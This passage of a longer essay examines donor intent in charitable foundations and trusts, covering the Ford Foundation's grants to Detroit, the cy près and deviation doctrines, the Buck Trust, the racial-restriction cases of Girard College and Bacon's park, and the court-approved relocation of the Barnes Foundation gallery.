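Fleishman disputes that the founders had a definite intent. He argues that departing from donor intent is "logically impossible" where nobody ever gave it concrete expression. Adam Meyerson, on the other side of the debate, called the foundation "one of the best examples of donor neglect" when he was president of the Philanthropy Roundtable. Fleishman replies that if the founders neglected to state an intent, their trustees can't have violated it.

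Wooster replies indirectly, trying to explain the letter away by attributing "donor neglect" to Fleishman, although Fleishman was quoting Meyerson and went on to reject the phrase. Wooster also concedes that the foundation began with "no restrictions on what it could do". His better argument is that Henry Ford's own giving shows what Ford cared about. Citing a 1964 history by William Greenleaf, Wooster reports that Ford gave away $37.6 million in his lifetime, about a third of his income, at a time when millionaires typically gave 5 percent. Most of his substantial support went to the hospital, the Edison Institute and Greenfield Village, an open-air museum beside the institute.

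Some evidence suggests that people at the time expected the foundation to continue this giving. After Edsel's death, Time's *Death & Taxes* reported that it was "ostensibly organized to finance" Greenfield Village, the hospital and other philanthropies. Fleishman's excerpt takes no account of such evidence, which does show a pattern of local giving. But the word "ostensibly" suggests that the magazine had doubts, and the article was about how the family might avoid inheritance tax. Henry could have had the hospital and the museum written into the charter, but didn't. Edsel, whose signature created the foundation, also had his own interests in the arts and humanities. So the founders' giving habits were known and partly different, but they left no instructions.

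That makes Meyerson's phrase a fair description of Henry and Edsel. Fleishman objects that Henry Ford II spent decades shaping the foundation. This is true, but it was Henry and Edsel who failed to leave instructions, and Ford II had to manage without them.

Whether later grants departed from the founders' intent depends on whether one judges them by Henry's own giving or by the charter. They clearly departed from his habit of giving near home. *Ford Abandons Detroit* calculates that in 2005 grants addressed to organisations in Detroit totalled only $698,000, against nearly $5.4 million for those in Oakland, California, a smaller city. The museum had not received a grant since 1973. But this neglect broke no term of the charter, which covers a school in Delhi as well as one in Dearborn.

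The same article accuses the foundation of abandoning free enterprise, and counts at least $50 million in 2015 grants to what it calls left-wing policy organisations. Henry surely believed in free enterprise, but he disliked charity because he thought capital did more good in business. A steward who took that seriously would have objected to the $85 million that the foundation gave to American orchestras in the 1960s as much as to any think tank grant. The founders' economic opinions therefore give no basis for objecting only to the grants that critics dislike.

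Fleishman's case also relies on Ford II's part in the changes, but a grandson can't authorise a departure on behalf of a dead founder. If Henry had left his shares on condition that the income support hospitals in Detroit, the unanimous vote of 1949 would have been the moment of drift, and Ford II would have been leading it. His participation does show that nobody took the foundation from the family by stealth. It also undermines the charge of capture, at least for the early years, because the family invited the outsiders in. But it isn't evidence of what Henry and Edsel wanted.

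The charter authorised these grants, because its purpose clause left the choice of causes open to the trustees. This permission is weaker than the one in Carnegie's letter, which explicitly told his trustees that they could change his causes, because it follows only from the breadth of the Fords' wording. Henry might well have hated the results, but he accepted that risk, perhaps without much thought, when he left his shares to a foundation with a charter that lawyers had written to exclude as little as possible. An AI steward that followed the charter perfectly could have approved every one of these grants.

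The foundation therefore did not drift from its written terms or stated purpose. The remaining complaint, that it showed little gratitude to its founder's city and hospital for a long time, seems justified, but the founders could have prevented this by adding a sentence to the terms.

### The return to Detroit

In 2015 Darren Walker, then the foundation's president, cited the resignation letter's "creature of capitalism" line in an essay defending a new focus on inequality. He argued that the foundation had an "obligation to capitalism", and that meeting it meant correcting the system's excesses with a stronger safety net and a more level playing field. *Ford and the Fords*, by Benjamin Soskis, calls this "impressive" rhetorical jujitsu. Soskis discloses that the foundation has supported some of his work.

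Walker's reading has some basis, since Ford II did ask the foundation to improve capitalism as well as strengthen it. But Walker passes over his complaint that the grants showed no appreciation of what capitalism had done. Conservatives and Walker have drawn nearly opposite programmes from the same few sentences. Even a clearer letter could not settle the founders' intent, because Ford II wrote it forty years after the charter, about a foundation that other people had endowed.

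The foundation's practical return to Detroit began before the essay. Capital Research Center dates the first amends to 2006. After the city declared bankruptcy in 2013, the foundation pledged $125 million to the Grand Bargain, the settlement that resolved the bankruptcy. It opened a Detroit office in 2017, and by 2019 it was giving more than $30 million a year in and around the city, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Walker and Edsel Ford II, a son of Henry Ford II, put the total over the decade after the bankruptcy at nearly $380 million. Their joint article for *Fortune* (2024) describes the old breach as a story with "no heroes or villains". As the leading representatives of the two sides, they had good reason to be gracious, but the size of the grants suggests they were serious.

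In February 2019 the board elected Henry Ford III, a grandson of Henry Ford II and the first family member to serve since the resignation. Walker had invited relatives to dinners with the trustees and to meetings about the foundation's work. Heather Gerken, a former dean of Yale Law School, succeeded Walker in November 2025 as head of the foundation, which has an endowment of $16 billion. In 2026 the board added a second descendant, the investor Jason Ingle, who is Henry Ford's great-great-grandson. Ingle praised the foundation's "singular dedication to fighting inequality" in its announcement.

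A descendant's approval is no better evidence of what Henry and Edsel wanted than Ford II's frustration was. Neither descendant has a seat by right of birth. The foundation's trustees elect one another for six-year terms, and the 1936 charter allows them to leave Detroit again, just as it allowed them to return.

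## When a court may change a founder's terms

The Ford Foundation's trustees could shift their grants from Detroit to Delhi without asking anyone, because their charter named neither place. Trustees bound by narrower terms usually have to ask a judge. The judge can apply cy près if the trust's purpose has failed, or deviation if only the way the trust is run needs to change.

The idea behind cy près is at least as old as Roman law. *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) describes a Roman city that received a legacy to hold yearly games in the donor's memory, though such games were illegal at the time. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust for the money to go back to the heirs, and wanted them and the city's leading men to find a lawful way to preserve the donor's memory. Judges still tend to assume, as he did, that a dead founder would rather have the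 money go to a similar purpose than to relatives.

### Cy près: replacing a purpose

Cy pres is short for a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The best-known American version of the doctrine is in the Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement isn't law, but courts often adopt its wording.

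A judge first asks whether the founder's purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. A fund to cure a disease that no longer exists has an impossible purpose. "Impracticable" is vaguer. Tait (2018) quotes the Iowa Supreme Court's remark that many people believe the term has no precise definition, and a Washington, D.C. judge who could not find a local case that defined it. A common test is whether following the founder's terms literally would defeat or substantially impair the purpose. Under that test, a court cannot change the terms just because the money could do more good elsewhere.

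If the purpose has failed, the judge asks whether the founder had a general charitable aim or cared only about one particular object. The founder of the imaginary Ashby sanatorium may have wanted to relieve tuberculosis and chosen a hospital as the way to do it, or she may have wanted only that hospital. If she wanted only the hospital, the trust traditionally fails and the property goes back to her estate, which in practice means her heirs. Many courts treat a gift-over, an instruction naming who gets the property if the purpose fails, as a sign of a narrow aim, because the founder has already chosen a substitute.

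The judge chooses a new purpose only after that. Under the old "as near as possible" standard, the obvious candidate in Ashby is a chest clinic in the same town.

American courts were slow to accept cy près, partly because the English Crown's version ignored the donor altogether. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009) describes *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), in which a Jewish donor had left £1,200 for a reading room where Jews could study Judaism, which the law did not then allow. The Crown used the money for a preacher and for teaching Christianity to children at a hospital. In 1832 Pennsylvania's highest court called the principle "grossly revolting to the public sense of justice". By 1860, courts in ten of the fifteen states that had considered cy près had rejected it. Twenty-seven jurisdictions first applied it after 1900, once judges had separated the courts' version, which tries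 to follow the donor's wishes, from the Crown's.

### Deviation: changing the means

Deviation applies to administrative terms, such as how trustees invest or how many of them there are. The judge doesn't have to find a general charitable aim, because the purpose stays the same. Trustees therefore have a reason to describe an awkward term as administrative, and courts have often confused deviation with cy pres, the doctrine for changing a charity's purpose. A court used deviation to let the Barnes Foundation move its art gallery.

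The judge asks whether circumstances have arisen that the founder did not anticipate, and how following the founder's terms would now affect the trust's purpose. Goldman (2005) explains in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* that the two most recent Restatements differ on the second question. Section 381 of the Restatement (Second) allows a change only if compliance would be impossible or illegal, or would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Section 66 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2003, requires only that the change "will further the purposes of the trust".

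Suppose the Ashby deed also told the trustees to keep the whole fund in railway bonds, because in 1920 nobody there imagined the railways would decline. Decades later the bonds pay $3 million a year, which just covers the hospital's costs, and a mixed portfolio would safely pay $4 million. The 1959 rule would not let the trustees sell the bonds, since the hospital can still treat its patients. They could probably sell under the 2003 rule, because another $1 million a year would treat more patients. If the bonds paid only $1 million and the wards were closing, either rule would let the trustees sell. If the founder had written that she expected the railways to decline and wanted the bonds kept anyway, the trustees would have difficulty getting permission to sell under either rule.

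The 1959 rule is stricter, but a court can still use it to override a founder's plain prohibition. According to its official comments, a court may let trustees sell a charity's land and rebuild elsewhere, even if the founder forbade it, when the charity has become impracticable on that site. The court may not do so if keeping the charity on that land was essential to the founder's purpose, so the judge has to decide how much the site mattered to the founder without being able to ask. Goldman argues that Pennsylvania's courts officially follow the 1959 rule but in practice apply something closer to the 2003 one.

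### What the uniform laws changed

The model Uniform Trust Code loosened cy près in 2000. Section 413 adds a fourth ground, "wasteful", to the three older ones. In the version in Montana Code Annotated's *Cy pres* (2023), a charitable trust whose purpose fails on any of these grounds does not itself fail, its property does not go back to the founder's successors, and the court may redirect it "in a manner consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes". (The settlor is the person who set up the trust.)

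Lopez explains that the drafters of this wording presumed founders have a general charitable aim, so anyone who opposes a change now has to prove that the founder had no such aim. They added "wasteful" to cover funds that have outgrown their purpose, where spending the excess in the same way would bring the public no further benefit. They also replaced "as near as possible" with "consistent with". The Restatement (Third) makes a similar change, and under its comments, a court choosing among reasonably close purposes should prefer the most useful. In Ashby, that preference would strengthen the case for tuberculosis clinics in India.

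A founder can still name another charity to take the money if the first purpose fails. But a clause sending it to someone other than a charity, such as the founder's family, takes priority over cy près only if the founder is still alive and gets the property back, or if the trust is less than 21 years old.

Many endowments belong to a charity outright and are covered by a different model law, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA). According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), 49 states have adopted it. A donor can consent to releasing or changing a restriction, but without consent the charity normally has to go to court. The court can change a term about investment or management if, because of unforeseen circumstances, the change would further the fund's purposes. It can change the purpose on the same four grounds as section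 413. The model text lets a charity act without a judge only for small, old funds. It suggests a limit of $25,000 and a minimum age of 20 years, with 60 days' notice to the attorney general. Large foundations' endowments are far above that limit, and a dead founder can't consent, so a judge nearly always has to decide.

### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow with no children, lived in Marin County, across the Golden Gate from San Francisco. She left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". She chose the San Francisco Foundation, which managed many donors' gifts for five counties around the bay, to make the grants.

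When Beryl Buck died in 1975, the tax authorities accepted a value of about $11.7 million for her shares in a small oil company, according to Dale's *The Buck Trust* (1987). Shell bought the company in 1979, and the shares brought in $253 million. Marin was by then the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* puts the trust's income at roughly $30 million a year, all of it for Marin, which had 7 percent of the Bay Area's population. The foundation now calls some of the grants questionable, including $20,000 to a homeowners' association for a professional swimming coach.

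In January 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it start spending part of the income in the other four counties after three more years. Buck's will included a fallback clause for other charitable uses, so nobody doubted that she had a general charitable aim. The case therefore depended on whether giving only in Marin had become impracticable.

That was hard to show. The foundation argued that the money would do more good elsewhere, not that it had met Marin's needs. A year earlier its director, Martin Paley, had written that worthwhile requests substantially exceeded the income and that he expected this to continue for at least five years. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence of needs in the other counties, which makes sense if the test is whether the purpose in Marin had failed. The foundation then had to show that its own Marin grants were inefficient, and its staff had to criticise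 charities they had long praised. Dale thinks this did the foundation great harm.

On 28 July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned. Some supporters of the change refused to settle, so Thompson still had to rule. On 15 August he held that cy près did not apply. He found that Buck might not have known exactly what her estate would be worth, but that she had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value".

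John Simon, a Yale law professor, sided with the foundation. He argued that foundations usually keep some proportion between the size of a fund and the area it serves, and that Buck had made a modest local gift that turned out to be enormous by "posthumous surprise". This is a good argument about what an informed founder would have wanted. But Buck signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, and all of them limited the money to Marin. Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, also recalled that she and her husband thought the shares were worth far more than their market price and told him not to sell. Cook was not neutral, since he opposed the petition as a co-trustee, but the five wills are hard to discount.

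The petition might also have failed on the newer ground of "wasteful." Even in Marin, the foundation would have needed to show that further spending brought the public no added benefit, and its own consultant had concluded that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. The ruling carries little authority in other courts because nobody appealed. Lawyers' fees, all paid out of the trust, came to more than $12 million, which was more than the tax value of the original bequest.

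Buck's limit was also looser than it seemed. Dale points out that she restricted where the money could be spent, but that people outside Marin could still benefit from it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*, in 1987 the court considered 21 proposals for major projects, looking for those most likely to benefit "all humankind". The San Francisco Foundation describes this as the court's own version of cy près, but the will's wording allows a research institute in Marin that helps people everywhere.

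### Girard College and Bacon's park

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant and banker who died in 1831, left the city a fortune to build and run a boarding school for poor, white, fatherless boys. In 1954 the school turned away two Black boys because of their race. Three years later, in *Pennsylvania v. Board of Directors of City Trusts*, the US Supreme Court held that the school's board was an arm of the state, so the refusal violated the Constitution.

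Pennsylvania's courts responded by replacing the city's board with private trustees, who could go on excluding Black children. Girard had chosen the city as trustee and had limited the school to white boys. The judges could no longer follow both instructions, so they removed the city as trustee. After long protests outside the school's walls and a new lawsuit, a federal appeals court ruled in 1968 that replacing the trustees had involved the state in discrimination. The first Black pupils entered that September, fourteen years after the two boys had applied. The rest of Girard's plan, a free boarding school for poor children, continued.

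Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia, made a similar gift with a different result. In his 1911 will he left land to the city of Macon for a whites-only park, and wrote that he thought the races should remain separate in their social relations. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that the park could not stay segregated, even under private trustees. Georgia's courts then held that segregation was an essential part of Bacon's purpose, so they could not use cy près to remove it. The trust failed and the land went to his heirs. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970) the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to two. Justice Black accepted the loss of such charities as a consequence of letting dead people control their property.

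Justice Douglas, dissenting, pointed out that the heirs couldn't give Bacon what he wanted either, because any restaurant or theatre they built on the land would have to serve Black customers. So the ruling enforced Bacon's condition without achieving his aim, and Macon lost its park. The Georgia courts had some basis for their reading of the will, since Bacon had taken care to explain his reasons. But few conditions are so important that a founder would clearly prefer no charity to one without them, and a court should expect strong evidence before finding one.

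Other courts have kept a charity going by removing its racial restriction. Georgia's own Supreme Court did this with a scholarship fund in 1973. Lopez describes a 2002 Maryland case in which a donor had left money to a Baltimore institution for "white patients who need physical rehabilitation", or to a university hospital if the gift was "not acceptable". The court struck out the racial condition and gave the money to the first institution. Lopez objects that the donor had already named who should get the money if the first gift failed, and he seems right.

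### What judges have to guess

Founders rarely say what they would want if their purpose failed, and most have probably never thought about it. An Ohio court quoted by Lopez admitted that a judge can only guess at what the founder "would have intended if he had thought about the matter". This is the same idea as the informed founder's wish, but here a judge has to put it into an order.

Judges sometimes guess very freely at a founder's intent. John Rood, a Michigan man worried about the future of American government, left about $452,000 to schools that would teach political science as he prescribed. His instructions took up eleven of his will's fifteen pages and named the books to use. If a school broke the rules, a rival that followed them could take its money for twenty-five years. In 1972 a Michigan court nevertheless found that Rood had a general charitable aim, and suggested courses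 in conservative politics or a course comparing conservative and liberal thought. Lopez calls this "interpretive gymnastics". The suggested courses stay fairly close to Rood's interests, but his detailed instructions make it hard to see his aim as general.

Other courts have kept closer to the founder's words. In *Beyond Donor Intent*, Magallanes describes a woman who left her home to her church in 1899 as a house for its pastor. When the church wanted to sell it and put the money into its general account, the court allowed the sale but made the church keep the proceeds for the pastor's housing. Magallanes thinks the ruling was too narrow, but it seems a sensible reading of a gift for a pastor's house.

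In a Hawaiian case, a donor gave a charity land for a park or education centre, but the land was unsuitable. The charity and the donor's heirs agreed that the charity should sell it and build a centre elsewhere. The first court refused, but the appeal court allowed the plan, relying heavily on the daughter's evidence of what her mother would have wished. Such evidence is valuable, but it is available only while people who knew the founder are alive.

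The critics disagree about which way judges err. Magallanes thinks they are too strict. Once a purpose has failed, she wants them to stop searching for the founder's private wishes and ask what a reasonable donor would accept, weighing the public benefit, the time that has passed, the administrative burden and the risk of discouraging future gifts. Lopez thinks the Uniform Trust Code is too lax, and wants courts to presume that founders have a specific aim unless someone proves otherwise. He warns that its phrase "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes" could even justify what the Crown did in *Da Costa*, because both the reading room and the preacher promoted education. That seems unlikely, since a judge would have to ignore the donor's wish that people study Judaism.

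Their disagreement is largely about what most founders would want if their plans failed. The Code's drafters believed the great majority would prefer another charitable use. Lopez replies that founders who never considered failure had no such preference. Neither side has surveyed founders. Ryan's study of published American cases up to 2019 found that courts have become gradually more willing to use cy près, and less willing where there is a gift-over or a private claim to the property. But published opinions probably leave out many unopposed petitions, so they may not reflect what courts usually do.

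Critics often warn that looser rules will discourage giving. Dale knew of no data on this when he wrote about the Buck case. He suggested checking whether donations had fallen in Britain after the Charities Act 1960 greatly widened cy près.

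## The Barnes Foundation: exact instructions changed by a court

Albert Barnes left far more detailed instructions than most founders do. He specified where each painting should hang, which day the public could visit, how the trustees should invest and what kinds of party they could not hold. Over half a century, Pennsylvania's courts changed most of these terms, and in 2004 a judge let the trustees move the gallery from the suburb Barnes had chosen to central Philadelphia.

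### A school with paintings

Barnes was born in 1872 in a poor part of Philadelphia and trained as a doctor. He made his fortune from Argyrol, a silver antiseptic that doctors put in newborns' eyes, and spent much of it on modern paintings when few Americans wanted them. His collection included 181 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes, 60 Matisses and 44 Picassos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

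Barnes wanted to use the pictures for teaching. Goldman recounts that Barnes, influenced by the educational thinker John Dewey, had his factory workers spend two hours of each working day studying philosophy together and showed them his modern art. In December 1922 he chartered the Barnes Foundation as an educational institution, gave it $6 million, and built its gallery beside an arboretum in Merion, in the suburban township of Lower Merion. Its stated purpose was to promote "the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". People who wrote asking to see the paintings often got a printed card saying that the gallery was not public and only students could come in.

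The arrangement of the pictures was part of the teaching. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006) describes walls covered from floor to ceiling, with works grouped by visual similarity and no labels except the artists' names. Barnes put old paintings beside new ones and hung tools and metalwork among them so students would compare shapes and colours. The foundation calls these groupings ensembles.

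Several paragraphs of the 1922 indenture protected this arrangement:

- Paragraph 9 closed the collection when Barnes died, so that the trustees could add nothing to it. After he and his wife were both dead, they could not put up any new building on the property either.
- Paragraph 10, which ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023) reprints, said that no picture in the collection "shall ever be loaned, sold or otherwise disposed of" unless it had decayed until it was worthless.
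- Paragraph 11 was a fallback. If the collection was destroyed, or the trust became impossible to administer, the property was to go to a purpose as close as possible to the original, in connection with an existing institution in "Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs".
- Paragraph 13 required all the paintings to stay "in exactly the places they are" when Barnes and his wife died.
- Paragraph 27 let the trustees invest only in the bonds of American governments, from federal to municipal.
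- Paragraph 33 banned receptions, tea parties, dinners, dances and similar "society functions" in the foundation's buildings.

The indenture also provided for free entry on public days for "the plain people", meaning those who worked in shops, factories and schools. Barnes allowed the public in only on Saturdays.

Barnes also tried to ensure that someone would enforce his terms after his death. Under paragraph 33, any citizen of Pennsylvania could sue to stop a society function, such as a tea party, and have the foundation pay the legal fees. It is odd that he guarded this term so closely when Goldman mentions no similar clause about the site of the gallery.

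### Court orders before the move

The first big court order partly enforced Barnes's indenture. He had allowed Saturday visitors, but after he died in a car accident in 1951, the trustees kept the public out. The state attorney general sued, and in 1960 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a gallery open only to "a selected restricted few" could not claim tax exemption as a public charity. The gallery opened to the public the next year. The courts then went beyond Barnes's terms by adding a second public day and Sunday afternoons, and in 1963 they allowed an entry fee of up to a dollar.

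Meanwhile, paragraph 27 was shrinking the endowment because it let the trustees buy only government bonds, which did not keep up with inflation or the cost of running the gallery. This made Barnes's instructions about the art harder to afford. In 1990 the foundation's president proposed selling some of the paintings, which D'Arcy (2019) says "made waves" because the indenture forbade sales.

The trustees then asked the county's Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts in Pennsylvania, to allow a tour. They argued that two of Barnes's instructions now conflicted, because he had banned loans but had also required them to keep the buildings in first-class condition, and only a tour could pay for the repairs. In 1992 Judge Louis Stefan allowed about eighty paintings to travel once, to Washington, Paris and Tokyo, and then to hang in the Philadelphia Museum of Art until the work was finished.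 He later added Fort Worth and Toronto, but reminded the trustees that the tour went against Barnes's expressed wishes.

Stefan died in 1994 and Judge Stanley Ott took over. When the trustees asked to add Munich to the tour, Ott refused because the tour had already earned about $3.5 million more than the renovation cost, so they no longer needed the exception. The trustees also argued that more people would see the art, but Ott called this irrelevant because the paintings had belonged to Barnes and his indenture decided who could see them. The Superior Court, a state appeals court, reversed the ruling, noting that the pictures would otherwise sit in storage while Munich was offering over $2 million. Ott had asked whether the trustees needed to break the rule, while the Superior Court accepted that breaking it would be useful. The tour raised about $16 million in total. *The Barnes Foundation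 can lend its artwork, court rules*, from the museum registrars' association ARCS, reports that Matisse's *La Danse* was damaged during the tour.

In 1995 the trustees also asked for wider investment powers, more public days, a $10 entry fee and permission to hold events. Ott allowed the wider investment powers, one extra day and a $5 fee, but refused the events. The trustees had already planned a gala dinner to celebrate the renovation, and about 540 guests had paid $500 or $1,000 each. Because paragraph 33 covered only functions inside the buildings, Ott let them eat in a tent but cancelled their tour of the gallery. The Superior Court reversed him again, reasoning that Barnes had meant to ban parties held for pleasure but not fundraisers. That reading is strained, because the clause lists "dinners" and expressly covers those given by the trustees.

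Ott's 1998 order on summer opening is a much better example of deviation. The indenture closed the gallery in July and August. Barnes explained the closure in a 1946 letter, saying he had spent $30,000 on air-conditioning and still could not protect the paintings from summer heat and damp. By 1998 the foundation had a climate-control system that could protect them, so Ott let the gallery open in those months. Goldman cites no comparable letter explaining why the gallery had to be in Merion.

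### The offer and the two rulings of 2004

The tour saved the foundation only briefly. In the late 1990s the foundation fought Lower Merion Township over parking and zoning, and in 1996 it sued the township and some neighbours for racial discrimination. By September 2002 the trustees were warning of imminent bankruptcy, and they asked the Orphans' Court to let them move the gallery.

Three Philadelphia foundations, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Lenfest Foundation and the Annenberg Foundation, had offered to help raise more than $150 million, but only if the gallery moved to Philadelphia, the board grew from five trustees to fifteen, and the trustees got more freedom to run the Barnes. The larger board would add fundraisers, but it would also reduce the influence of Lincoln University, a historically Black university that nominated most of the existing trustees. Lincoln at first opposed the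 plan. It dropped its opposition after Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, negotiated a compromise and promised the university more state funding.

In his first ruling, on 29 January 2004, Ott allowed the larger board and some other operational changes under the doctrine of deviation. He found that the terms being changed were administrative, that Barnes could not have foreseen the circumstances, and that keeping the terms would substantially impair the foundation's purpose. He wanted more proof before allowing the move. The trustees had not shown "clearly and convincingly" that it was necessary, and he needed to be persuaded that it was "the least drastic deviation that will stabilize The Foundation's future".

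The judge told the trustees to bring evidence on whether they could raise $50 million or more for the endowment by selling art that did not hang in the gallery, or land in Chester County, where Barnes had owned a country estate called Ker-Feal. They also had to produce a business plan for the proposed move to Philadelphia.

After six days of hearings in September, Ott ruled on 13 December 2004 that the foundation had met his standard. He rejected the sale of other assets because the amount raised "would not halt the foundation's downward financial spiral". He approved a plan for three sites: the foundation would recreate the Merion rooms inside a larger building in Philadelphia, keep the arboretum, archives and a research centre at Merion, and develop Ker-Feal as a living museum. He called this "the least drastic modification necessary to preserve the organization".

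He wasn't confident that it would work. He wrote that the foundation's forecasts might fail once the excitement had faded, and that "nothing could surprise us", since the foundation had insisted not long before that it would never try to move the gallery. A supplementary order nine days later let the trustees set their own opening hours, hold fundraising events, show other people's art, and sell any work that did not hang in the gallery.

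### Whether the move met the deviation test

The trustees had to satisfy the stricter 1959 rule on deviation, including its protection for a site that was essential to the founder's purpose.

The trustees had a good case that Barnes had not anticipated the circumstances. He left what looked like a large endowment and probably thought it would last. But they or their predecessors had caused some of the trouble, since years of litigation had helped drain the endowment. Goldman compares this with an earlier Pennsylvania case in which trustees let coal mining ruin the farm under a boys' school and then got permission to move the school. Refusing such requests would punish the charity for its trustees' mistakes, so judges tend to grant them.

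The foundation's purpose was easier to preserve than its location. The charter's stated purpose is education and the appreciation of art, and a bankrupt foundation can provide neither. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle*, an opinion piece defending the ruling, stresses that Ott never considered replacing this mission.

Whether Merion was essential is harder to decide. The bylaws place the gallery "in the Township of Lower Merion", and paragraph 13 says that the paintings must stay exactly where they are. The trustees did not ask to change paragraph 13, because they read it as a rule about each picture's position relative to its neighbours, which they could obey in a new building by copying the old rooms. Ott agreed. Nothing in the indenture expressly forbade a move, and paragraph 11 shows that Barnes could imagine his art in Philadelphia if the trust failed.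 Goldman found several cases in which Pennsylvania courts had let charities move. In one, a collector named Johnson had wanted his pictures kept in his own house, but a court let the city show them at the Philadelphia Museum of Art.

The ruling had support in precedent, though Ott cited almost none of it. The weakest part of the ruling is the finding that no milder change would be enough.

Opponents thought the foundation could sell other assets. Ott had set the amount needed at $50 million, which would yield about $2.5 million a year if the trustees spent 5 percent of it. Goldman puts Ker-Feal at $16 million, so most of the rest would have had to come from art in storage. An opponent writing in Broad Street Review, a Philadelphia arts publication, complained that Ott dismissed the sales out of hand. Selling art would have violated paragraph 10, which forbade any sale, whereas no paragraph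 expressly forbade a move. But Barnes built his lessons around the pictures on the walls, and selling a few from storage would have disturbed his design much less than leaving Merion. The trustees eventually got permission to sell art and to move.

Goldman argues that a court would almost certainly have refused the move if the donors had not made it a condition of their money. On that view, the donors created the necessity that Judge Ott then found. A rich outsider could change the terms of any struggling charity in the same way, by offering to rescue it only if it drops a term the outsider dislikes. The defence is that such an offer works only when the charity is failing and nobody else will help. Donors may attach conditions to their own money, and Ott could not order them to pay for the foundation to stay in Merion.

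So it matters whether anyone else would have helped, and the trustees did little to find out. In February 2004 Lower Merion's commissioners voted 14 to 0 to ask the foundation to stay. Ott found that the foundation had "no interest in reaching out for the olive branch", and wrote that "we will never know" whether the two sides could have agreed. ArtsJournal (2008) adds that the trustees failed to enlarge their board promptly after Ott allowed it in January, although new members might have brought in money. Its author, a critic of the move, believed that the trustees could have raised enough in Merion. This is hard to prove, but the trustees had the burden of proof. If nobody could know whether a deal with the township would have worked, they had shown only that the move was the least drastic plan they were willing to carry out.

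Supporters also pointed to public access. About 60,000 people a year visited Merion, where township rules limited attendance, and the foundation predicted more than 200,000 in Philadelphia. In a statement from Pew Charitable Trusts (2004), the three funders called the ruling "a great day" and stressed art education for people of all walks of life. Wider access is a good reason to welcome the move, but it is a weak legal argument, as Ott himself had said in 1995 when he ruled on Munich.

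### The attorney general and the missing opponent

Ott had to test the trustees' case largely by himself. Three Barnes students opposed the move, but only as friends of the court, so they could not demand documents or appeal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation spent at least $1.5 million.

That left the attorney general, Mike Fisher, but his office announced its support for the petition before the hearings began. In his January opinion, Ott wrote that the office had "an absolute duty to probe, challenge and question every aspect" of the changes and was the only party with the power to demand information about other options. Instead, he wrote, its lawyers had sat "as second chair" to the foundation's counsel, "cheering on its witnesses". ArtsJournal's *Ott Blot* (2010), by a journalist who attended one of the hearings, reprints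 the passage in which Ott calls this "an abdication of that office's responsibility".

The foundation later replied that an attorney general need not defend every clause a founder wrote. It argued that the duty is to the public, whose interest lay in keeping a weak charity from closing or selling part of its collection. This is a reasonable view of the office and fits the 1960 case, in which the attorney general also sided with public access. But it doesn't answer Ott's complaint, because an official who favoured the move could still have asked the trustees for their accounts and for evidence that they had looked for money elsewhere.

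Another opponent's account, in Broad Street Review, reports that the state had set aside $100 million for the project and that nobody mentioned it in court. Judge Ott learned of the money in September 2006. When a campaigner asked him whether it was material and might have affected his decision, he answered yes to both in writing. It isn't obvious which way it would have affected him. State money for a building in Philadelphia would have made the move look more viable, but it would also have raised the question of why the state could not help in Merion.

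Every later challenge failed on procedural grounds. In 2005 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court threw out the only appeal against the 2004 decree. Justice Saylor wrote that the case turned on whether the appeal was filed in time. Montgomery County and a campaign group called the Friends of the Barnes Foundation then asked Ott to reopen the case. He dismissed both petitions for lack of standing in May 2008, in an order quoted by PA Elder, Estate and Fiduciary Law Blog's *"No Standing" for Barnes Foundation Petitioners* (2008).

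The Friends tried again in 2011, relying on remarks Fisher had made in *The Art of the Steal*, a 2009 documentary. They argued that Ott might have ruled differently had he known that the attorney general had helped engineer the move. The Los Angeles Times article *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* reports that in October 2011 Ott refused to reopen the case, found "no basis for finding fault" with Fisher, and called the attempt legally frivolous. That ruling is hard to reconcile with Ott's January 2004 opinion. He then ordered the challengers to pay $40,000 of the foundation's costs, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

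One of them, the lawyer Richard Feudale, appealed. Pennsylvania Superior Court's *In re Barnes Foundation* (2013) confirmed that he had no standing, but cancelled his $15,000 share of the costs because his petition had deserved examination. By then, people had asked the courts several times whether the attorney general had done his duty, but none of them had legal standing to do so.

### The gallery since 2012

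The new building opened in May 2012, five miles from Merion, on land that the city leases to the foundation for 99 years at a total rent of $10. Ott's fears about money have not come true so far. The Barnes Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplemental Information* (2025) shows investments of $154 million in June 2025. That total includes Calder Gardens, a new venue, supported by the foundation, for the work of the sculptor Alexander Calder. Excluding depreciation and donor-restricted gifts, operations nearly broke even that year, with a deficit of about $468,000 on costs of $26.6 million.

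Admission and tuition fees brought in $2.9 million, about 11 percent of those costs. The foundation depends far more on gifts, memberships and investments, so the move worked mainly by attracting donors. The old visitor limits at Merion therefore look less important to the foundation's survival than they seemed in 2004, though these figures don't show whether donors would have come to Merion.

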